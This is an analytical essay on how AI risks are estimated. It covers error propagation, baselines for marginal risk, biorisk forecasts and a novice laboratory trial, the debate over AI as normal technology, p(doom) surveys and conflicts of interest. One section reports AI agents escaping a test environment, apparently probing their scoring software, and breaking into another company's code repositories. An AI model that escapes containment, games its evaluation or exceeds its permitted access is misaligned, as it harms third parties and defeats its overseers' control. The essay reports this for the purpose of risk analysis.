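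Suppose each of the five numbers could be three times too high or too low. The true figure could then be anywhere from about four deaths a year, if all five are too high, to 243,000, if all five are too low and the true figure is 3⁵ = 243 times the estimate.

If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel. The spread then grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is typically a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in each direction, which gives a range of roughly 86 to 12,000 deaths. But the errors may have a common cause. An analyst who overrates AI will probably overestimate both the chance of success and the chance that defences fail. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the spread rises to a factor of about 70.

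Multiplying five middle estimates also gives a figure below the average, because tripling a factor adds more deaths than dividing it by three removes. If each estimate has a 90% range of a factor of three either way on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the average is about 3,000 deaths a year, compared with the 1,000 found by multiplying the middle estimates.

Better evidence on one step helps less than people might expect. Even measuring one of the five numbers perfectly would reduce the typical spread only from 12 to 9.

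### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a technology adds beyond what was possible without it. Analysts estimate it by comparing the risk when the technology is available with the risk in a baseline case, and the estimate can depend heavily on which baseline they choose. Suppose 10% of beginners complete a dangerous task with an AI model, 8% with the internet alone and 1% with a library alone. The model raises the completion rate by two percentage points over the internet baseline, but by nine over the library baseline.

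Research on AI and biological weapons changed its baseline in this way. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Soice and colleagues looked at what people could learn from language models about developing a pathogen. They concluded that such models would make "pandemic-class agents widely accessible", but did not compare the models with the internet. RAND researchers then formed teams from 45 participants and randomly assigned them to plan an attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. The teams with a model did not produce significantly better plans. No team had a model without the internet, so the experiment could not show how much a model helps by itself.

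The right baseline depends on the decision, and it is not always the internet. A company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably compare it with what people could use anyway, including rival models, but a government deciding whether to regulate all such models needs to compare the present with a world that has none of them. If every company compares its new model only with the last one on the market, each release can look harmless while the total risk grows. For example, five releases that each raise a beginner's chance of success by 20% over the model before would together multiply it by about 2.5.

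### Forecasts of biological risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the whole chain from capability to harm for one danger, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. The model has six parts: how many people have each level of training, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

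He then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped with planning an attack. Without new safeguards, the number of people able to carry out such an attack would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise less, about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try. By his estimate, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, enough to count as "severe harm" in the framework OpenAI uses to set precautionary risk levels for its models.

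The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. The top of the second range is more than 80 times its bottom. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's report gave similar middle estimates, 0.1% without the help and 0.6% with it, but his figures may have influenced theirs.

Other researchers asked people to estimate the risk directly instead of building it up from parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The participants then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain capability.

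The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

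Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Anyone who had accepted the 1.5% forecast should then have put the risk at 1.5%, since the forecast's condition had come true. But when the institute later surveyed a different group about a very similar outbreak, the median was again 0.3%. The two groups may have had different opinions, or the original experts may have imagined a much more capable AI than o3. Someone who thinks a test result is years away may picture everything else AI will be able to do by then, so their forecast is about that later world rather than the test score.

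### The trial of 153 novices

A high score on a virology test establishes a capability, but it doesn't show that a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. They had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show to keep the internet-only group from getting AI help.

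Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the main result extends from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. At the upper end, about 17% of people with AI would succeed, ten percentage points more than without it. The trial therefore can't rule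 out an effect of the size Righetti assumed, even on these simplified tasks. (Righetti is also one of its authors.)

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, AI probably helped somewhat, but it may have made no difference or made success less likely. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, which also suggests a modest benefit. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into capable virologists in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that the models gave no help at all.

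Experts had expected the models to help much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists who did not yet know the result. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters said 8% and 16%. AI had reached the virologists' level on the written test sooner than experts expected, but it then helped beginners less than they expected. Raising every estimate of biological risk to correct for the first mistake would have made the second one worse.

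Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. That fivefold advantage only roughly doubled the median estimate, from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because an attacker would still need a motive, materials and a way to evade the authorities.

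### What the 2025 models can tell us about later ones

The trial's most durable result is probably its baseline of about 7% of novices completing the core tasks with the internet alone, because that figure doesn't depend on which AI models are available. Later researchers can reuse the design to see whether the gap between the groups has changed, although nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models yet. Respondents to Parry and colleagues' second survey expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

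We can learn more about later models from why people failed than from the success rates. In one task, the AI models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those are errors of knowledge, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer models built for biology already make fewer of them. Participants also had difficulty keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn such skills by watching somebody. A better chatbot might not quickly make these skills easier to learn.

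Automation might remove a beginner's need for manual skill in the laboratory. *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's survey of trends in AI and biology, describes laboratories that customers operate remotely and AI agents that use biological software. Users may also get better at working with AI, since 40% of the people who had it never uploaded an image for it to examine.

The trial may also exaggerate what beginners could do, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials. A real attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI. Anyone who concludes from the trial that AI will not help novices in future needs an argument about which of these obstacles will last.

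### Does slow adoption limit the harm?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect technologies to spread slowly. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. A sudden advance in methods does not remove the delays at the later stages.

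"AI as Normal Technology" cites a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The paper also cites electricity, which took nearly 40 years to make factories noticeably more productive because owners first had to redesign them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

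In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team replied that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. While hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, doctors started asking ChatGPT, and in one survey 76% said they used it for clinical decisions. The team also thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter far more than the average firm. An AI company, for example, can use a new model in its own research immediately.

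In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critic, oliviahelens, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. She is right that one doesn't follow from the other, because a process can start slowly and accelerate later.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the AI Futures Project in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say that the two sides mostly talk past each other, and that even an AI that improved its own design could not overcome external obstacles. For example, a drug trial takes time even if a highly capable AI designed the drug.

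Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for effects that depend on average use, such as productivity or unemployment. But a single determined user may be enough to cause harm, and criminals don't need the approvals that slow adoption in hospitals. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that an AI model usually can't determine whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud, so society should put its main defences at later stages, in email filters and in checks on people who buy biological materials. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study also expected screening of DNA orders to help, but when they lowered their risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, they were assuming protections inside the AI models as well.

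### When AI agents attacked a real company

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that the escape began on 9 July and the attack on 11 July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

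No person had asked for the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the software that scored their test worked. In the chain from capability to harm, the AI agents were themselves the users, and they succeeded outside the laboratory.

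The size of the damage has to be assessed separately. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach insists on describing separately what the agents accessed, what they could have altered and what reached the public. The agents got into a small number of code repositories and obtained permission to change them. Hugging Face says it found no unauthorised change in any software it released. This is reassuring, though the company could have missed a change.

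Before July, the claim that AI agents might break out of a test and attack another company was speculative. In Betz's terms, that possibility is now verified. Whether agents could do this repeatedly without anyone noticing, or cause a catastrophe, is still speculative. One incident also gives a poor estimate of the base rate, especially when outsiders don't know how many similar tests ended without trouble.

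The incident is a problem for part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They expect risks to come mainly from the use of AI in the world, and they argue that a badly behaved system would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. Here the harm came from a less important setting, and slow adoption by hospitals and factories did not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the attack fell far short of a catastrophe, and that better security, which they recommend, would have helped.

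### Dark speculation

It would have been useful to estimate the cost of such an attack before one happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this for severe AI accidents. They worry that people judge future dangers by the worst thing they have already seen, and that nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has imagined.

Under one proposal, a team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes, including their causes and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters, the specialists who decide what to charge for a risk, then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new scenarios. In the simplest version, an event that underwriters expect once in 200 years at an average cost of $10 billion adds $50 million to the expected annual loss.

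American terrorism insurance is a precedent for using detailed scenarios. For its 2024 survey, the government's programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive material over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction. Insurers could therefore look up which buildings they covered in the area and estimate the claims, which they could not have done for "a terrorist attack on a large city".

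Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. One good reason is that people who have spent weeks on a story tend to find it believable. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but makes that exact course of events less likely. Underwriters therefore need to price the whole family of similar events, since details such as whether a bomb goes off at eleven or at noon don't matter.

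The terrorism precedent supports using the method to estimate a disaster's cost but not its likelihood, because the government asked insurers only how much the Atlanta bomb would cost them. Underwriters know what buildings and hospital care cost, but they have almost no record from which to estimate how often AI will cause a disaster. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under their assumptions, their process can improve on a forecast based on past events alone, but they accept that deep uncertainty would remain.

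Some planners prefer to leave probabilities out. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that an influenza pandemic topped the British government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. They suggest writing eight varied AI scenarios for each of four kinds of threat and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each one. In a small pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries was useful under most of the strategies they compared. They had rated only 13 of 65 government abilities, mostly by their own judgement, and they don't put much weight on the resulting ranking.

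The two methods are useful for different decisions. A government can set up an emergency team without knowing whether the chance of needing it is 0.1% or 1% a year, but an insurer needs a probability to set a premium.

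## Putting a probability on an unprecedented catastrophe

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, believes there is at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. He called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. People in the field call this kind of estimate a "p(doom)". Nobody can calculate it by counting past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct.

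A probability has meaning even for an unprecedented event, because it describes the speaker's confidence. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 10 red balls and 90 white ones. They can report that confidence honestly and still be badly wrong. The dispute is mostly about whether anyone else, particularly a government, should rely on the number.

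### Numbers about different events

Writers often list famous people's estimates together, although the estimates refer to different events. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10% to 50% chance that his invention would destroy humanity, and that Daniel Kokotajlo gives about 80% that AI kills everyone. Alexander also cites a conditional estimate from Paul Christiano, who thought that if AI reached human level, "doom" was as likely as not to follow soon after.

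Dario Amodei gives a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of ...", as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him. Most people might survive such an event. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two estimates for extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is higher than Irving's, but it is conditional, so his overall estimate could be lower.

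The probability of a catastrophe also depends on what people are doing to prevent it. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that this approach doesn't work for AI, because AI exists only if people build it and companies try to make it controllable as part of ordinary product development. His conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, because a forecaster can state which policies an estimate assumes, as Williams did.

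### What AI researchers say

Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the fourth round of their survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, they wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,052 replied. They analysed 1,580 responses after removing people they had invited by mistake.

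The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high answers. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

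Reporting this as a 10% chance of extinction misquotes it, because the question also covered a future in which everybody lives but AI permanently rules. The question also set no deadline. Wording affected the answers in the 2023 round too. Grace and colleagues reported that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied. The true share of researchers who would give a probability of 10% or more could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the others would, to about 95%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is likely, but a larger sample with the same response rate would leave the same range. Grace defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

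Estimates can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a similar question from the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to come, and the question they answered differed slightly from the survey's.

The researchers' other answers suggest that many of them don't treat their number as a guide to action. Asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace than the current one and 34% chose a faster one, though some of the latter may think faster progress is safer. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A person can consistently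 give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about something else, but few people would worry more about something else if they had a 10% chance of dying in surgery next week.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of putting the survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. The 10% figure matches the human median, but the match adds little evidence, since the models presumably learned from text in which people discuss such figures.

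### Forecasters who failed to agree

Better information may not settle disagreements about AI risk, because people who exchanged arguments for weeks still gave very different estimates. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group were all experts on the subject, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The institute reported that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the project.

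*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the reasons behind the two groups' estimates, which are more informative than the estimates themselves. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, a difference that another week of learning facts about AI would not settle.

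Part of the disagreement may be about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. A question that covers only the years up to 2100 makes their views look further from those of the concerned group than they are.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel answered a more precise question in May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

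| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, late 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
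| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

The rows with different events can't be compared directly. The 2026 panel's event is milder than extinction in that most people would survive it, but it excludes a takeover in which few people die.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments relying on estimates of AI existential risk, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

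- Forecasters can count similar past events, as a car insurer does. But the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents tell us almost nothing about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- They can calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and the governments that regulate it will develop.
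- They can point to their own record. But a good record on elections doesn't show skill at forecasting extinction, and rare events make skill hard to measure.

AI as Normal Technology illustrates the last problem with two imaginary forecasters. Both always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for their Brier scores to show reliably who is better.

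The setup makes the problem look worse than it is. If both forecasters answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out and roughly 80,000 questions are enough. If the true probability is below 1% on every question, about 800 are enough. A tournament could therefore identify people who habitually overestimate the probability of unlikely events. It still couldn't show that skill at forecasting bank failures and earthquakes extends to forecasting extinction from AI, so the objection about past records still applies.

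Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The claim about forecasters fits poorly with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a median of only 0.38%. The essay deliberately omits reasons why estimates might be too low, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

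The essay's weakest step is Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about the same unprecedented future. Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on their newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil. He agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether, given the same uncertainty, those policies should not also help if the risk is high.

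A writer at Planned Obsolescence who is far more worried about AI still sympathises with the essay. Courts exclude rumours even when they are informative, and requiring policy to rest on established science helps keep out bad ideas such as vaccine bans. But the writer fears that this rule could be fatal with AI, because the field changes faster than researchers can gather solid evidence.

### Refusing to give a number

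Someone who declines to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and a safety measure that costs $10 billion would remove 1% of whatever risk there is. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the expected saving is

p × 0.01 × $100 trillion = p × $1 trillion

The measure is worth its cost if p is above 1%, so it would be justified at the concerned group's 20% but not at the sceptics' 0.12%. A minister who accepts these invented figures, wants the lowest expected cost and rejects the measure is acting as if p were below 1%. But his decision doesn't show how far below 1% he puts p, and he might have rejected the measure for another reason, such as its effect on civil liberties.

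In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander named the common mistake of arguing that the future is completely unpredictable and therefore everything will be fine. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that existential risk from AI was "a distant possibility" like every other future, and that we should go ahead with AI.

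Alexander considers several ways to repair the argument, using the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. One could say that the base rate of things killing humanity is very low, but there is no base rate for alien starships. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want and give each a 1% chance, but then anyone could lower the estimated danger by inventing more stories. Or one could demand proof before giving the danger any probability. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, as if that were evidence it couldn't.

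Base rates for AI are at least as hard to establish. None of a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed off humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. Alexander counters with about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100%. Bloggers call this exchange "reference class tennis". It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no past record will settle the probability, but it is equally a reason not to be reassured by the lack of a record.

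Alexander says that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50%. This advice is flawed, because applying it to "AI will cause extinction", "AI will end poverty without causing extinction" and "AI will do neither" gives probabilities that add up to 150%. He gave extinction 33% himself and says he has thought about the question a lot, but he doesn't explain in the post how he reached that figure.

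A better version of Cowen's argument is that if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of restricting it either. That is a reason to doubt both sides' predictions, but it doesn't justify going ahead with AI development.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Estimates of very small probabilities need an extra check. In a 2010 paper that used the Large Hadron Collider as its example, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that an argument that a risk is tiny may contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake can matter more than the risk the argument calculates.

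Suppose an argument concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1%. The total is

(0.999 × 0.000001) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. About ten of the eleven parts come from the possibility of a flaw. If the engineers improve the system until the argument yields one in a billion, the total falls only to about 10 in a million. Checking the argument, or finding a separate one that doesn't share its assumptions, would do far more.

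A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic for forecasts about AI. A blogger found errors in the model behind *AI 2027* within months, and METR corrected its curve fitting after publication. If one argument in ten is flawed, the total probability rises to about 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%.

The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance that AI will kill everybody. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall risk is 73%.

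The correction also depends on guessed numbers. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the total in the original example is only about 1.1 in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom making a similar point about errors in risk assessments, and reply that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. They are right, but people can look up how often reviewers find serious mistakes in similar work.

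### Ranges and sets of probabilities

Giving a range can avoid false precision, but "1% to 20%" can mean several things. It might cover most experts' answers, the estimates one person thinks she might reach with more time, or all the figures she considers reasonable.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a full distribution, which shows how likely he thinks each possible level of risk is. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, but he warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. If a forecaster thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the mean is 2.8%, although three of the four figures are 1% or less. The mean is still the figure to use for a single decision that she must make today, while the spread shows how much she might gain by learning more first. A distribution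 is less simple than a single number and requires even more guesses.

Some philosophers and statisticians prefer to use a set of probabilities, an approach called imprecise probability. Someone who cannot choose between 0.12% and 20% keeps every value in that range, without treating any as more likely than the others, and tests each option against all of them. The $10 billion safety measure is worth its cost only if the probability is above 1%, so the range does not settle whether to adopt it. A measure with the same effect that costs $1 billion is worth its cost above 0.1%, so it is worth its cost at every value in the range. The concerned group and the sceptics could both support it without agreeing on the risk.

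The main drawback of using a wide set of probabilities is that it often doesn't settle which choice to make. New evidence may not help much either. If a finding is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, it raises a probability of 0.12% to about 1.2% and a probability of 20% to about 71%, which more than triples the gap between them in percentage points.

Lohn recommends a related method that separates evidence from ignorance. For example, you might have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you judged only by the sides you had seen, you might give a probability of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know.

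Under this method, a 25% chance of catastrophe can describe very different positions. One expert might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe and three-quarters against. Another might have almost no evidence, split in the same proportion. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is.

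He admits that the answers would still be guesses, and that rules for combining them can produce strange results. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' combined Belief is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Anyone using the method has to find out whether the experts meant ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen.

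### Words instead of numbers

Rough numbers are better than undefined words for stating a probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "Meaningful risk" could mean 1% or 40%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its probability terms fixed numerical meanings. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The panel can separately state its confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. An author could therefore call a catastrophe "very unlikely" and add that confidence in this judgement is low.

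The scale works badly for extinction because the most important differences are at the low end. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both the sceptics' 0.12% and one in a million, although the first is 1,200 times the second. The concerned group's 20% would count as "unlikely", which many readers would take as a reason not to worry. People can also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as optimistic about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt the danger, would call someone an optimist only if their p(doom) was about a thousandth of Khan's.

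A speaker can also give reasons for concern without giving a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction but praise it for being blunt without pretending to quantify anything. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on its probability, and they recommend treating AGI forecasts in the same way. This approach keeps attention on reasons that people can check. But without a number, people can't tell whether a burdensome measure is justified or score the claim later, and two people can endorse the same reasons while one privately puts the probability at 0.1% and the other at 50%.

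### How to use each kind of statement

- Give a single probability only with the event, the deadline, the policies it assumes and an account of how you reached it. Use it to show where you stand relative to a decision's break-even point, and don't present it as a measurement.
- Quote a survey as a report of opinion, with the exact event, the median, the spread and the response rate. Don't use it as the probability itself.
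- When you give a range, explain what its ends represent. If you also give a distribution, use its mean for a decision you cannot postpone and its spread to judge whether more research is worthwhile.
- With a set of probabilities, choose measures that are worthwhile across the whole set where you can. If there are none, say that the set doesn't settle the matter and explain what else you relied on.
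- Use Belief and Plausibility to show how much of an estimate is ignorance, and name the rule you used to combine experts.
- Use words such as "unlikely" only with their numerical meaning beside them, and switch to numbers for risks below 1%.
- If you give reasons without a number, say which of them matter most and what evidence would change your mind. Don't then act as if the risk were zero.
- Before relying on a very small or very large probability, add the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, and test how much the answer changes with that guess.

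## Disclosing what the speaker stands to gain or lose

Readers often can't check claims about advanced AI, because companies hold much of the evidence. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. When readers can't check a claim, knowing what the speaker stands to gain or lose helps them decide how much to trust it.

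People who call for safety measures and people who oppose them should therefore both disclose their stakes, which can be money, position, funding, reputation or a cause. Having a stake is not misconduct. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a definition under which a person has a conflict of interest if something tends to make their judgement less reliable, whether or not they act on it.

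### Who has a stake

| Speaker | Possible reasons to stress the danger | Possible reasons to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Rules that burden rivals more, a reputation for caution, the impression that their products are powerful | Sales, freedom from regulation and lawsuits |
| Staff with shares | The same, through the share price | The same, and their jobs |
| Evaluators | More demand for evaluations | Access to models, friends at the companies, future jobs there |
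| Nonprofits that rely on donors | Donors who worry about AI | Donors who own shares in AI companies |
| Investors | Shares in companies that strict rules would protect | Shares in companies that strict rules would burden |
| Academics | Grants and publications for finding problems | Start-ups, company grants, data and computing power |
| Former employees | A new career as a campaigner, a wish to justify leaving | Shares they still own, agreements not to criticise the company |

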